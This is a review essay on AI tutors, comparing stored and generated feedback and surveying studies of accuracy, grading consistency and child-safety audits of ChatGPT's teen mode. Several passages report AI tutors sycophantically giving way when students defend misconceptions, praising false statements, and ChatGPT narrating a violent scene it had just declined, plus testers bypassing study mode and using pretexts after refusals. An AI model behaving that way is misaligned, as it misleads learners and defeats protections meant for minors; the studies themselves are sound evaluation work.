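Both raters judged 52% of the retrieved comments accurate, compared with 68% of Mistral's and 86% of GPT-4's. They judged 91% of GPT-4's comments relevant, compared with 76% of the retrieved ones. At least one rater found 11% of the retrieved comments demotivating, compared with 1% of GPT-4's. When asked which comment they would give a pupil, the raters chose GPT-4's about three-quarters of the time.

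Both raters accepted 52 of the 100 retrieved comments, but that does not mean the other 48 were wrong. One rater accepted 57 and the other accepted 85, so 57 + 85 − 52 = 90 were accepted by at least one rater, and only 10 were rejected by both. Both raters rejected 8 comments from Mistral and 1 from GPT-4. By this count, the retriever was barely worse than Mistral, the generator trained on the same comments, while GPT-4 was still far ahead of both.

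The retriever's main handicap was probably its bank of teachers' comments, which Baral and colleagues say were often vague, irrelevant or too short to be useful. In one of their examples, a pupil had to write an equation for "the opposite of negative seven". The answer appears in the data as "-7=7", which is false, yet the teacher gave it full marks and wrote "Great job!" Perhaps the pupil typed a second minus sign that was lost when the data were processed. Either way, a retriever that finds this entry will return the same praise to the next pupil who writes −7 = 7.

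A bank that experienced teachers had written and checked would surely have done better, though GPT-4 didn't need one. The experiment is therefore a fair test of cheap retrieval, in which developers reuse whatever comments they have, but a poor test of retrieval from a more expensive, teacher-written bank.

The retriever did have one advantage over GPT-4, in that its marks for new answers agreed better with the teachers' marks. It copied each mark, along with the comment, from a stored answer that a teacher had already marked. Agreement beyond chance was 0.36 for the retriever and 0.27 for GPT-4, where 1 would be perfect. The difference is partly because teachers gave full marks more freely than GPT-4 did.

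This evidence all concerns single comments. In a conversation, the tutor has to respond to the pupil's replies, and the Italian retriever did this poorly. In addition, the ASSISTments retriever sends its suggestions to a teacher, who can reject the bad ones before a pupil sees them.

### Templates for mistakes that somebody foresaw

Rule-based tutors have a template message for each mistake their designers anticipated, with gaps for the details of the exercise. This is considerably safer than sending the most similar old comment.

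*Can Large Language Models Replicate ITS Feedback on Open-Ended Math Questions?* (McNichols, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models could learn to write such messages. The data were 26,845 wrong answers to 100 word problems about linear equations, taken from a large mathematics tutoring system. The system's designers had anticipated 11 kinds of mistake, such as swapping the slope and the intercept. McNichols and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B on 100 examples at a time, then compared the models' messages with the templates on 500 others. Their main score, BLEU, ranges from 0 to 1 and measures how many short sequences of words two texts share.

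With training and an example of the same mistake to copy, GPT-3.5 scored 0.51 on new answers and 0.50 on questions it had never seen. So a model can adapt a message an author wrote for one exercise to another quite well. New kinds of mistake were much harder. When the examples didn't have to match the pupil's mistake, GPT-3.5 scored 0.22 on kinds of mistake covered in its training and 0.12 on new kinds.

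In one word problem, a golfer loses balls during a round. The pupil had the right numbers but had apparently confused the starting amount with the rate of change. The template's advice was to think about what stays constant. A model trained only on other mistakes generated a question about whether the number of balls goes up or down. McNichols and colleagues call this question misleading because it points the pupil towards a different mistake.

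These scores can't show that templates are better than generated replies, because the templates were used as the answer key. A model could write a true and helpful message in its own words and still score close to zero. The lower scores on new mistakes also come from a comparison with templates that wouldn't exist in practice. If the template writers hadn't foreseen a mistake, their system would have no message for it, and the choice would be between a doubtful hint and no hint.

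When the researchers told GPT-3.5 which mistake the pupil had made, its score rose from 0.51 to 0.58. Mistral's fell from 0.34 to 0.25, perhaps because it confused similarly named labels, such as "forgot intercept" and "negated intercept". A rule that recognises the mistake could therefore help a good model write the message, though a weak model may do worse with the extra information.

### Course chatbots

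Students also ask questions about their courses, such as when an exam is or what a technical term means. Jill Watson, a program that answers such questions at Georgia Tech, has used several of the methods in turn. According to *AI-Powered Learning* (2020), the 2016 version had a library of questions and answers from earlier semesters, and the 2019 version took its answers from the syllabus. A later version searches the course documents and has GPT-3.5 write an answer from what it finds.

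In *Jill Watson*, Taneja, Maiti and colleagues (2024) put 150 questions to a generative version of the tutor and to an older version, which used a database of course information and a list of frequently asked questions. Four students wrote the questions from the syllabus, the textbook and video transcripts, and deliberately included some that these documents couldn't answer. The generative version gave passing responses to 76.7% of the 150 questions, and the older version to 26.0%.

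Much of that difference arose because the older program was built to answer questions about deadlines, grading and other practical matters, while many of the test questions were about the subject of the course. But when it had no answer, it often didn't say so. Based on the percentages, it gave wrong or confusing answers to 67 of the 150 questions, compared with 22 for the generative version.

Taneja and colleagues also counted answers that could mislead students in a damaging way. The generative Jill Watson gave two, while OpenAI's Assistants service, a rival system using the same GPT-3.5 model, gave 17. Only 31.3% of the rival's answers passed. The two programs differed in how they searched the documents and, probably, in how readily they replied that they had no answer. These choices affected the results so much that it makes little sense to speak of the error rate of "a GPT-3.5 tutor".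 The paper gives no figure for damaging answers from the older program, which would matter most for a comparison with stored replies.

Their test of offensive language has the same gap. They tried to provoke both generative systems into insulting students but left out the older Jill Watson, arguing that its template replies "cannot be toxic". That argument is reasonable for a small set of templates that developers wrote themselves, but it would be much weaker for the 2016 version's library of past answers, unless somebody had read them all.

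The best result for stored text comes from PET, a course chatbot at the University of Applied Sciences Karlsruhe. It searches a lecturer's annotated slides and can return a definition word for word. In a comparison published in 2024, its developers put 281 questions to PET and to several versions that used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Two people who knew the course well rated the truthfulness of the answers from 1 to 7. PET averaged 6.54. GPT-4 with access to the slides and lecture transcripts came next with 6.06, and the models without any course material averaged about 5.4.

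The design of the test partly favored PET. The developers excluded unanswered questions and requests for clarification from these averages, so a program could protect its score by declining to answer. About 200 of the questions were drawn from the lecture transcripts using ChatGPT, and therefore suited a program that contained the lectures. The generators also lost marks for definitions that were correct in general but different from the lecturer's, although this is a real defect for a student who will sit the lecturer's exam.

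Other raters, who did not know the course, scored how much they trusted the answers. They gave PET 3.59 and GPT-4 without course material 6.31, although PET had scored higher for truthfulness. Raters tended to trust longer answers more, and PET's were short. They also trusted a program less when it admitted that it had no answer. If students react the same way, some will leave an accurate but terse tutor for a chatbot that is wrong more often.

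### Comparisons with newer models

No published test from 2025 or 2026 seems to compare whole retrieved replies with replies generated by current language models. The closest recent work, *Large Language Models Approach Expert Pedagogical Quality in Math Tutoring* (2025), compares how language models, expert tutors and novice tutors replied to the same pupils' mistakes in mathematics. The models identified the errors and guided the pupils almost as well as the experts did, but taught and wrote in a different style.

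That comparison involves no retriever, but it suggests how good one would have to be. Even a retriever that always chose well would struggle to beat the experts, because they wrote each reply for the specific mistake, while a bank can only offer replies that experts wrote for other pupils. Language models' replies are already nearly as good as the experts'. So the case for a reply bank in mathematics now depends much less on better teaching than on teachers being able to read every reply before a pupil does.

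## How often generated tutoring is wrong, and how much it varies

The case for generated replies depends heavily on how often they are wrong. A tutor has to solve the problem, judge what the learner has written, and keep its own statements correct through a whole conversation. It can be good at one of these tasks and bad at another, so a single error rate isn't enough. Language models have become much better at solving problems, but the evidence on the other two tasks is more mixed.

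### Right answers and faulty conversations

Gupta and colleagues tested five OpenAI models, all from 2024 or earlier, on solving problems and tutoring. They used 110 problems of 22 types, generated with correct solutions by the Apprentice Tutors, a traditional tutoring system for college algebra. On average, the models got 85.5% of the final answers right, ranging from 74.5% for GPT-4 to 97.3% for GPT-4o.

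For the tutoring test, evaluators posed as students. They gave each model the same 30 problems, asked it to guide them without revealing the answer, and worked through its hints. Two reviewers then read the 150 dialogues and passed a dialogue only if everything the model had written was correct. On average they passed 56.6%. Since 88.6% of the dialogues ended with the right answer, at least 32% did so despite containing a mistake, which a test of final answers alone would have missed.

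Some errors were slips in intermediate calculations. In others, a model marked a correct step as wrong or rejected a correct answer, sometimes only because of its form, such as √4 instead of 2. Even so, the reviewers rated 90% of the dialogues as high-quality tutoring, on a scale that covered clarity, feedback and encouragement. They rated 93% of GPT-4's dialogues as high-quality but found fewer than half free of error, so a tutor's manner is a poor guide to whether it is correct.

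The 56.6% is uncertain, because the reviewers disagreed about at least 18 of the 150 dialogues. For o1-preview, one reviewer passed 22 of 30 dialogues and the other passed 15. Real students might also have asked different questions, but Gupta and colleagues did not want to expose them to a tutor that might mislead them.

Solving school mathematics is no longer the main limit for current models, and they presumably make fewer mistakes in conversation too. Liu and colleagues found incorrect content in 10.1% of the course chatbot conversations they studied, compared with 43.4% of the dialogues here. The comparison is loose because the chatbots covered other subjects and a language model did the checking.

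### Judging a learner's work

Judging a pupil's solution takes a different ability from solving the problem, because the model has to follow the pupil's method, including any wrong turn, instead of choosing its own. Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, gave six models 1,002 wrong solutions to primary-school word problems and asked them to name the first wrong step. GPT-4o found it in 54.5% of the solutions, compared with 18.3% for random guessing. When the prompt also contained a correct solution, GPT-4o's score rose only to 63.6%. LearnLM-1.5-Pro, a Google model designed for teaching, did about the same. On 2,077 solutions to harder problems, GPT-4o scored 39.3% without the correct solution and 43.7% with it.

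The oddest result came from Qwen2.5-72B-Math, a model trained to solve mathematics problems. Giving it the correct solution lowered its score on the easier problems from 45.0% to 30.4%. When it first had to write a corrected version of the student's work, its score fell to 19.1%, barely better than guessing. In one example, it left the student's error in place and added new errors so that the last line matched the correct answer, yet it could do the same step correctly when it solved the problem itself. Across all six models, the ability to solve a problem was only weakly related to the ability to find a student's mistake in it.

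This test is strict, because a model fails if it names the step next to the wrong one, even though a pupil might find the mistake from that hint. Every solution contained an error, so the test can't measure how often a model would find fault with correct work.

*Confirming Correct, Missing the Rest* (Yasir, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of misjudgement in propositional logic, where students derive a conclusion from premises by applying rules, such as inferring B from "A" and "if A then B". With only 15 rules, a program could work out every valid step in 32 problems from a university course, so the researchers knew for certain whether a step was right. They could also identify valid detours, which are correct steps that bring the student no closer to the conclusion.

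Each of seven models first took the student's role and proposed a next step at 516 points in the proofs. The same model then judged each step and wrote feedback under three conditions. It received only the best next step in the first, that step and the reasoning behind it in the second, and both of these plus a first draft of the feedback to review in the third. This produced 516 × 7 × 3 = 10,836 solution-feedback pairs.

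All seven models were nearly perfect at recognising the best steps, but they did much worse with wrong steps and detours:

| Model | Wrong steps approved (%) | Valid detours rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 28.7 | 38.6 |
| o3 | 30.0 | 40.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 70.6 | 12.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68.6 | 17.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 28.3 | 54.7 |
| Mistral Large | 54.4 | 26.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.5 | 91.1 |

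Gemini and DeepSeek approved most of the wrong steps. Llama rejected almost all steps except the best, though its figures come from fewer than 50 cases. In one example, the simulated student claimed that "if B then not N" is the contrapositive of "if not B then not N". The real contrapositive is "if N then B", but the feedback opened with praise for recognising the contrapositive.

The extra information made almost no difference to how well the models judged the steps. Having a model review the draft feedback did not reliably help either. When the draft had missed an error, the reviewing model often missed it too.

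These rates may overstate the problem for human students. Each model evaluated its own steps, and whatever caused a mistake could also have kept the model from detecting it. The program also counted a step as wrong if the student reached a valid statement but named the wrong rule. All seven models are also fairly old.

Telling a tutor what the student's misconception is may not help either. *MisconceptDialogue* (2026) ran more than 5,000 dialogues between simulated students and five small open models acting as tutors. Some prompts named the student's real misconception and others deliberately named a different one, but the tutors scored almost the same in both cases.

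The most encouraging evidence about newer models comes from exam marking. In *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models*, Schaus and Ronval (2026) had gemini-3.8-flash mark 1,752 handwritten papers from a Belgian mathematics entrance exam held in June 2026. For each question, the model received a list of criteria, such as the correct use of a particular formula, and decided whether the answer met each one. Ordinary code then added up the points.

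The model's totals differed from the human examiners' by an average of 4.7% to 7.1% of the full mark, depending on the paper. In 85% to 92% of cases, the model and the examiners agreed on whether a paper passed. Some of the disagreements arose because examiners had clicked on the wrong box and, for example, given full marks for a blank answer.

A smaller open model, glm-5.3-flash, was more lenient. Its marks on the calculus paper were too high by 9.7% of the scale on average, apparently because it accepted steps that only resembled the right formula. So some 2026 models still approve wrong work quite readily. Even for the better model, a conversation is likely to be harder than marking an exam, because a pupil can say anything and nobody has written criteria for judging it.

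Misjudged answers are also much less common than some other faults in tutoring. *From Solver to Tutor* (2026) tests models as mathematics tutors for children up to about 14 and breaks down how their replies fail. Factual errors, including right answers marked wrong and wrong answers marked right, made up 4.8% of the failures, while vague questions that avoided teaching anything made up 23.4%. A vague question is never false, so a tutor that asked little else could have a very low factual error rate.

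### Agreeing with a learner who is wrong

A tutor can judge an answer correctly and then back down when the pupil objects. This is a form of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user even when the user is wrong. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, tested for it in GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, two leading models of late 2025 that now have successors.

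The main test used 252 misconceptions from six subjects. In each dialogue, a simulated student states a misconception, the tutor responds, and the student pushes back. The student may cite an authority ("my notes say I'm right"), appeal to the tutor's kindness ("please don't tell me I'm wrong"), or use advanced jargon that doesn't apply, such as terms from relativity in a question about basic mechanics. The tutor fails if its next reply endorses the misconception or substantially blurs the correction.

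The tutors failed in 14.1% of 4,529 replies. The two models had almost the same overall rate but different weaknesses:

| Model | Authority (%) | Appeal to kindness (%) | Jargon (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 16.8 | 18.1 | 7.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15.3 | 8.9 | 17.9 |

Some combinations of model, subject and tactic did much worse than these averages. GPT-5.2 gave way in 28.6% of economics cases where the student appealed to kindness, and Claude in 30.2% of chemistry cases where the student used jargon. How confident the student sounded usually made little difference.

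The true rates may well be higher. The two models that wrote the replies also judged them, and GPT-5.2 faulted none of its own replies, while Claude faulted 14.1% of them. Kasneci and Kasneci read the 530 replies the judges disagreed on and classed 520 as sycophantic. They also read 98 replies that both judges had passed and found 10 more that were sycophantic. If that proportion held for all of the roughly 3,900 replies that both judges passed, the overall rate would be about 23%. But 98 is a small sample, and other readers might disagree about which replies are tactful and which give in.

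These rates apply only after a student has defended a misconception. The share of sycophantic replies should be much lower over an ordinary lesson, because students don't defend misconceptions in most of their messages.

Some tutors agree with false statements without any pressure from the student. Tio, Sinha and Varakantham (2026), in *Hey Chat, Can You Teach Me?*, give the example of a tutor that replies "That's a good insight!" to a student who thinks water freezes at 32°C. (It freezes at 0°C, which is 32°F.) They had GPT-4.1 read dialogues with simulated students and count the tutor's replies that affirmed a student's false statement or failed to correct it. SocraticLM, a model trained to teach by asking questions, produced 83 in about 135,000 words, while a small model the researchers trained produced 40 in 148,000. If a typical reply is 50 words, that is about one reply in 32 for SocraticLM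 and one in 74 for the researchers' model.

Tio and colleagues blame training that rewards encouragement, which is plausible but not established by their figures. They trained their own model to score well on five qualities, such as stimulating curiosity and adapting to the learner, and correctness wasn't one of them. However, two models without this training each made one such error in fewer than a thousand words. Those rates are higher than the trained models' rates, but they come from far too little text for a fair comparison.

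*Large Language Models Approach Expert Pedagogical Quality in Math Tutoring* reports that language models responding to the same pupils' mistakes as expert tutors were more polite and pressed the pupils less about accuracy. Replies tended to be rated higher for teaching quality when they pressed for accuracy and lower when they were very polite. Training a tutor mainly to be pleasant could therefore make it a worse teacher.

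### Whether the same answer gets the same feedback

A school can't predict what a tutor will tell a particular pupil from the tutor's error rate alone. *Can We Trust LLMs as a Tutor for Our Students?* (Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch, 2025) examined the feedback that GPT-4 gave 70 students on a mock statistics exam at the University of Munich. GPT-4 had the correct solution and marking scheme for each of the 38 exercises, but 167 of its 2,389 pieces of feedback (7.0%) contained an error. The researchers counted anything that might confuse a first-semester student as an error, including mistranslated words.

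The students who most needed help got less reliable feedback. The error rate was about 11% for feedback on wrong answers and 2.6% for feedback on correct ones.

Two repeated mistakes account for 38% of the faulty feedback. One exercise introduced a new table, but the model kept using an earlier one, which led to 34 errors. Another exercise recorded only whether a household had children, and in 30 cases the model treated this as the number of children. Thirteen exercises had no errors.

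Students could easily spot some of the errors, such as the ten cases in which the model rejected the answer 0.3021 euros because the official solution gave 30 cents. Other errors were harder to notice. In 14 cases, for example, the feedback showed one formula for the chi-squared statistic and explained a different one. The model rarely invented details, though in a question about owning dogs or cats, it mentioned birds and fish.

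Students who gave identical answers could get quite different explanations. One multiple-choice question asked for the measures of central tendency, which are the mean, the median and the mode. Among students who chose the mean and the median but missed the mode, one was told little more than that the mode was also correct, while another got definitions of all three. Neither piece of feedback was false.

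GPT-4 could be much less reliable without an official solution to work from. *On Assessing the Faithfulness of LLM-generated Feedback on Student Assignments* (Jia, Cui and colleagues, 2024) tested its comments on students' reports about software projects and found that 23.5% of the content contradicted the report or had no basis in it. A BART model trained on instructors' comments did slightly worse, at 27.1%. A typical invention would be a complaint about small text in screenshots when the report has no screenshots. Both models are old. Students could also catch many of these errors, because they know what is in their own reports.

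*Beyond Unit Tests* (Hajizada, Ansari and Di Caro, 2026) measures how much a model's marks vary when it marks the same work repeatedly, which none of the evidence above shows. Four OpenAI models each marked homework by 23 machine-learning students five times. GPT-4.1 gave 65.2% of the students the same total every time, and no student's total varied by more than one point. GPT-5 did so for only 13.0%, and one student's total varied by five points.

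The likely reason is temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness there is in the choice of each word. The researchers could set it to zero for GPT-4.1 but no lower than 1 for GPT-5. GPT-5 was less repeatable, although it may have been just as good a marker on average. Even with the temperature at zero, about a third of the students got different totals on different runs.

Schaus and Ronval had gemini-3.8-flash mark 435 geometry papers four times. Any two runs gave a paper the same total 67.5% of the time, and their totals differed by an average of 0.58 points out of 40. The model's totals differed from the human examiners' by an average of 1.89 points, more than three times as much. The list of criteria probably helped keep the marks steady, because a total can change only if the model judges an answer differently against a criterion.

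A model's replies also vary because each one depends on the conversation so far. *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading* (2026) compared the marks a model gave when it assessed each piece of work separately with those it gave when it could see its earlier marking. Agreement was only 0.374, where 1 is perfect. A pupil who asks a tutor the same question at the start and end of a lesson could likewise get two different answers.

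Human feedback also varies in quality, sometimes more than generated feedback. In *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026), human raters scored 79% of a language model's comments on students' work at 8 or above, compared with 62% of teaching assistants' comments. The model's comments also varied less in quality.

### From one reply to a whole session

An error rate per reply can look reassuringly small until one considers how many replies a learner receives. Suppose each reply has a probability p of being wrong. It is then right with probability 1 − p, and if errors are independent, all n replies in a session are right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one error is therefore

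1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For a session of 20 replies, and for a class of 30 pupils who each have such a session, this gives:

| Wrong replies (%) | Chance that a pupil gets at least one (%) | Wrong replies expected in the class |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 9.5 | 3 |
| 1 | 18.2 | 6 |
| 2 | 33.2 | 12 |
| 5 | 64.2 | 30 |

A tutor that is right 98% of the time will give one pupil in three at least one wrong reply per session. To bring that chance below 1%, the developers would have to cut the error rate to about 0.05%, or one reply in 2,000.

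The formula can also convert an error rate per dialogue into a rate per reply. If the dialogues in Gupta and colleagues' test averaged ten replies, then 43.4% of dialogues with an error corresponds to about 5.5% of replies, and GPT-4o's 25% corresponds to 2.8%. A tutor that makes an error in nearly half its dialogues could therefore still get about 19 replies in 20 right. Two error rates are directly comparable only if both count replies or both count dialogues.

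In practice errors aren't independent, and a pupil's chance of seeing one depends on how they cluster. Suppose a pupil does 20 exercises and gets one reply on each, and 5% of replies are wrong on average. If all the errors come from two exercises on which the tutor is wrong half the time, the pupil's chance of seeing at least one error is 75%, higher than the 64% in the table. If the errors instead come from a few conversations in which the model misreads the problem at the start and then builds on its mistake, most pupils would see no errors and a few would see many.

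The errors in the Munich exam clustered strongly by exercise. Clustering is bad for a class because many students may learn the same falsehood, but it makes the errors easier to find. The two worst mistakes each affected nearly half the students, so a teacher who had tried those exercises five times with typical answers would very probably have found both.

Rare errors are much harder to rule out. To be 95% confident that fewer than one reply in a thousand is wrong, a teacher would have to check about 3,000 randomly chosen replies and find no errors. That is slightly more work than reading all 2,715 replies in the Italian tutor's bank, and the teacher would have to repeat it whenever the developer changed the model.

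## Tests and field records of inappropriate output

An AI tutor can get every fact right and still send a child something no teacher would send. Inappropriate replies are harder to count than factual errors, because whether a reply is suitable depends on who reads it and what they have just written. Some researchers have looked for such replies in the messages a tutor sent to real pupils, and others have posed as pupils and tried to provoke inappropriate replies.

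### Causing harm, going along with it and posing as an expert

*Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2021) describes three ways in which a chatbot can harm its user. One is the instigator effect, in which the chatbot itself produces harmful content, as Tay did. An AI history tutor would do the same if it made a racist joke while explaining the slave trade. Whether content is harmful depends partly on the audience. One chatbot told its users that Santa Claus was definitely dead, which few adults would mind but a six-year-old might.

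In the yea-sayer effect, the user writes something harmful and the chatbot agrees or fails to object. For example, a pupil might write "Girls can't do algebra anyway", and the tutor might reply "Ha, fair enough! Now subtract 5 from both sides."

In the impostor effect, the chatbot gives unsafe advice on a matter that needs an expert, such as a medical question, an emergency or talk of self-harm. A pupil revising for a chemistry exam might ask how many caffeine tablets she can take to stay awake, and the tutor might work out a dose. Dinan and colleagues cite a 2018 study of voice assistants in which a participant told Siri about taking a strong opioid painkiller and asked how many drinks would be all right that evening. Siri set an alarm for 10 p.m., and the participant concluded that it was safe to drink until then.

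The yea-sayer and impostor effects depend on the conversation, so a teacher who reads a reply bank in advance can easily miss them, along with other errors that depend on context. A reviewer who has the wrong audience in mind can miss even the instigator effect. For example, the chatbot that announced Santa's death was reading out a newspaper article written by a person.

Filtering a language model's training text has a similar limit. Dinan and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model trained on filtered conversations was less offensive but still responded badly to abuse. To avoid the yea-sayer and impostor effects, a program has to recognise that the situation is sensitive.

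In one experiment, the most successful way to keep a chatbot inoffensive was to check both sides of the conversation with a classifier, a program that sorts messages into categories. Whenever the classifier detected something offensive, the chatbot sent a stored reply.

### A field record from Rori

Rori, a mathematics tutor on WhatsApp, used a similar arrangement with real pupils. Most of its users are low-income middle-school pupils in Ghana, Liberia, Rwanda and Sierra Leone. Levonian and Henkel worked with its developers to add a GPT-3.5 conversation before mathematics practice (*Safe Generative Chats in a WhatsApp Intelligent Tutoring System*, 2024).

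The subject is growth mindset, the idea that people can become better at things through practice. The tutor asks whether the pupil agrees that being smart is a choice, compares the brain to a muscle, and asks for something the pupil has learned to do well. It then asks which mathematics topic the pupil finds difficult. The developers instructed the model to end every message with a question, and they limited the conversation to ten turns. (They also tested generated answers based on a mathematics textbook, but this conversation didn't use one.)

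A filter checks every message from the pupil or the model. It starts with a list of unambiguous swear words, which is crude but easy for parents and teachers to understand. OpenAI's moderation model then scores the message from 0 to 1 for several kinds of content, such as harassment, violence and self-harm. To set the thresholds, Levonian and Henkel asked 17 educators and system designers to provoke the tutor. In 57 conversations, they found 39 messages that the filter should have flagged.

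GPT-3.5 writes none of the replies to flagged messages. If a pupil sends an ordinary insult, the program hides the message from the model and asks the pupil, in words that educators wrote, to continue more appropriately. If the message appears to involve self-harm, threats or sexual content about minors, the program ends the conversation and emails the staff. A fixed message tells the pupil that a real person needs to look at this, that someone might get in touch, and that Rori will not reply until then.

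In a classroom trial with 109 pupils in December 2023, the filter flagged nothing. Levonian and Henkel read 100 randomly chosen conversations of the 252 and found nothing it should have flagged. They then opened the conversation to pupils at home. Between 13 February and 1 May 2024, 8,168 pupils had 8,755 conversations containing 126,278 messages.

Levonian and Henkel judged none of GPT-3.5's messages objectionable. Their highest moderation score was 0.044, while one pupil's message scored 0.989. The moderation filter flagged fewer than 8 in every 10,000 of the 54,384 messages pupils wrote. The only one it classed as high-risk was a false alarm, containing violent language but no sign of self-harm.

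They also examined 48 conversations in which a message had scored at least 0.1 without reaching the threshold for action. In 40 of them, a pupil had written something that called for caution or correction. GPT-3.5 responded appropriately in 37 of these and ignored the remark or equivocated in the other 3, which is the yea-sayer effect. With only 40 conversations, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 20%.

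This is strong evidence that GPT-3.5 rarely insulted or threatened anyone in this conversation, but weaker evidence about subtler faults. A moderation model checks for abusive, sexual or violent language, so it would probably not flag a misplaced "Good idea!" or bad medical advice. The researchers themselves mainly monitored the latest and riskiest conversations. They looked for yea-saying only where a pupil's message had a raised score, so the three cases they found are a minimum.

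The tight structure also limits what the record shows. Levonian and Henkel credit the structure with eliminating the impostor effect, and they are probably right, since a pupil answering questions about practice has little reason to ask about medicines. A tutor that lets pupils raise any subject would lack this protection.

No pupil disclosed anything serious either, so the deployment did not really test the most important safeguard. This is unsurprising even for a deployment of this size. If one conversation in 10,000 contains a disclosure of abuse or suicidal thoughts, the chance that 8,755 conversations contain none is 0.9999⁸⁷⁵⁵, or about 42%. At the same rate, a service with a million conversations a year would receive about 100 such disclosures.

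Levonian and Henkel argue that passing a serious message to a person is more ethical than generating a reply on the spot. They concede that just ending the conversation isn't ideal, and suggest connecting the pupil to a live person or a contact at school instead. A pupil who writes about abuse and is told that the tutor will not reply for now might well regret writing at all.

### Adults posing as teenagers

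Auditors can test rare situations by creating them. In the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fake friend* (2025), researchers opened ChatGPT accounts for three invented 13-year-olds, one interested in self-harm, one in eating disorders and one in drugs. PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* reports that anyone could sign up by entering a birthdate that made them at least 13. The researchers prepared 20 prompts for each character and recorded conversations lasting up to two hours. They classed 638 of 1,200 replies, or 53%, as harmful.

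*Researchers Posed as a Teen in Crisis* (Vilcarino, 2025) summarized this for teachers as harmful advice "half the time", which is accurate only for conversations built around dangerous questions. If all 1,200 replies answered the 60 prepared prompts, each prompt received 20 replies, so the result also depends heavily on which prompts the researchers chose.

Within months, chatbots had improved at handling explicit messages about suicide and self-harm, according to Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025). The report still rated the use of ChatGPT, Claude and other chatbots for mental health support an unacceptable risk to teenagers, because they handled the wider range of mental health conditions poorly. That same month, the Family Online Safety Institute tested ChatGPT's parental controls with a simulated teenager's account. It found risky content, weak age checks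 and delays before the controls took effect, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards*.

Those tests predate the current product. In August 2026, OpenAI promised stronger built-in protections for users aged 13 to 17 (*Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026). Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute had already spent several weeks testing ChatGPT on teenagers' accounts, and it repeated the prompts after the launch. Its report, *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), covers more than 4,000 prompts, about half of them from before the launch, but does not name the underlying models.

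The testers registered accounts with ages from 13 to 17, and ChatGPT never asked them for proof. For some tests they played characters with a family history, an opening problem and instructions for how the conversation should get worse. One 13-year-old character asks how to injure herself more seriously. When ChatGPT refuses, she asks again, pretending that it is for a school project and later that it is about cooking. Other tests used fixed prompts. Three psychiatrists who treat children and adolescents chose 201 prompts that, in their judgement, called for a crisis resource, such as a hotline or a doctor. The institute compared ChatGPT's replies on 13-year-olds' accounts before and after the launch:

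| What the reply contained | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33 | 23 |
| Referral to a specific kind of medical or mental health professional | 68 | 58 |
| Any crisis resource | 77 | 74 |
| Encouragement to talk to a trusted adult | 87 | 94 |
| Urgent wording, such as "right now" | 88 | 78 |

The product scored below the institute's 95% threshold both before and after the launch. The fall from 77% to 74% amounts to about six prompts and could easily be chance. The fall in replies naming a hotline is more convincing, at about 20 prompts, and the changes on particular topics were much larger. The share of replies naming a hotline fell from 63% to 3% on depression prompts and rose from 4% to 58% on prompts about drugs and alcohol.

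The institute cannot tell how much of this came from the teen mode, because OpenAI may have changed the underlying model at about the same time. Either way, a school that had tested ChatGPT in July and approved its replies about depression would have been wrong about them by September, and would have had to test again to find out.

A stored message naming a hotline would help only if the program could detect when to send it, and ChatGPT did this poorly. It offered crisis resources in reply to 27 of 30 prompts about ADHD (attention deficit hyperactivity disorder) that the experts thought needed none. It also omitted them from about a quarter of the replies that needed them.

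ChatGPT seldom produced the most obviously harmful content. It refused all the romantic and sexual role-play that testers explicitly requested, and it generally did not provide methods of self-harm or plans for restricting food. The clinical reviewers judged much of its mental health advice sound. But there were exceptions. In one violent role-play, ChatGPT declined to act out a scene in which a woman threatens herself with a gun, then began narrating it in the next sentence.

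In the subtler failures, ChatGPT seemed too ready to agree with the user. One tester told it about going three days without sleep, hearing voices and receiving secret messages, then claimed to have been joking and asked it to forget everything. ChatGPT deleted the disclosures from its memory, although it also recommended talking to an adult. After the launch, the share of its replies to the crisis prompts that contained a question, such as whether the teenager was safe at that moment, fell from nearly all to 13%.

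Parents can link their account to a teenager's and receive an alert if a conversation becomes dangerous. The testers opened more than a dozen new linked accounts and held explicit conversations about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for up to an hour, but no alert arrived. They received four alerts in the whole audit, all for accounts with weeks of such conversations. When OpenAI reviewed a draft, it told the institute that alerts begin about three hours after the accounts are linked. This explains part of the failure, because some of the test accounts were newer than that, but others were older. Fowler (2026), a member of the institute, maintains in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* that the conclusion stands. The institute has seen apps designed for teenagers' mental health phone a parent within 15 minutes of a similar disclosure.

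Some of the problems would matter less in a school's own tutor. One is the failure to recognise young users, since a school that creates its pupils' accounts already knows how old they are. For a week, testers using accounts registered to 19-year-olds sent ChatGPT about 1,000 prompts about puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework, and eventually stated that they were 13, but it never moved them to the teen mode.

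The audit also covered homework. ChatGPT's study mode is meant to guide pupils with hints and questions, and parents can set hours during which new conversations start in it. During those hours, a button labelled "Show me the answer" appeared with 43% of replies on a 13-year-old's account. Pupils could also leave study mode by deleting the prefix "@study" from a message, after which ChatGPT completed every assignment the testers gave it. When study mode was off, ChatGPT usually suggested turning it on, but did the homework in all 80 trials.

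The Youth AI Safety Institute didn't measure how often the study mode taught something false. Before its tests, however, its *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* had described a fault in one of OpenAI's examples. An interactive picture of the ideal gas law had sliders for the variables, but moving one did not change the others as the law requires.

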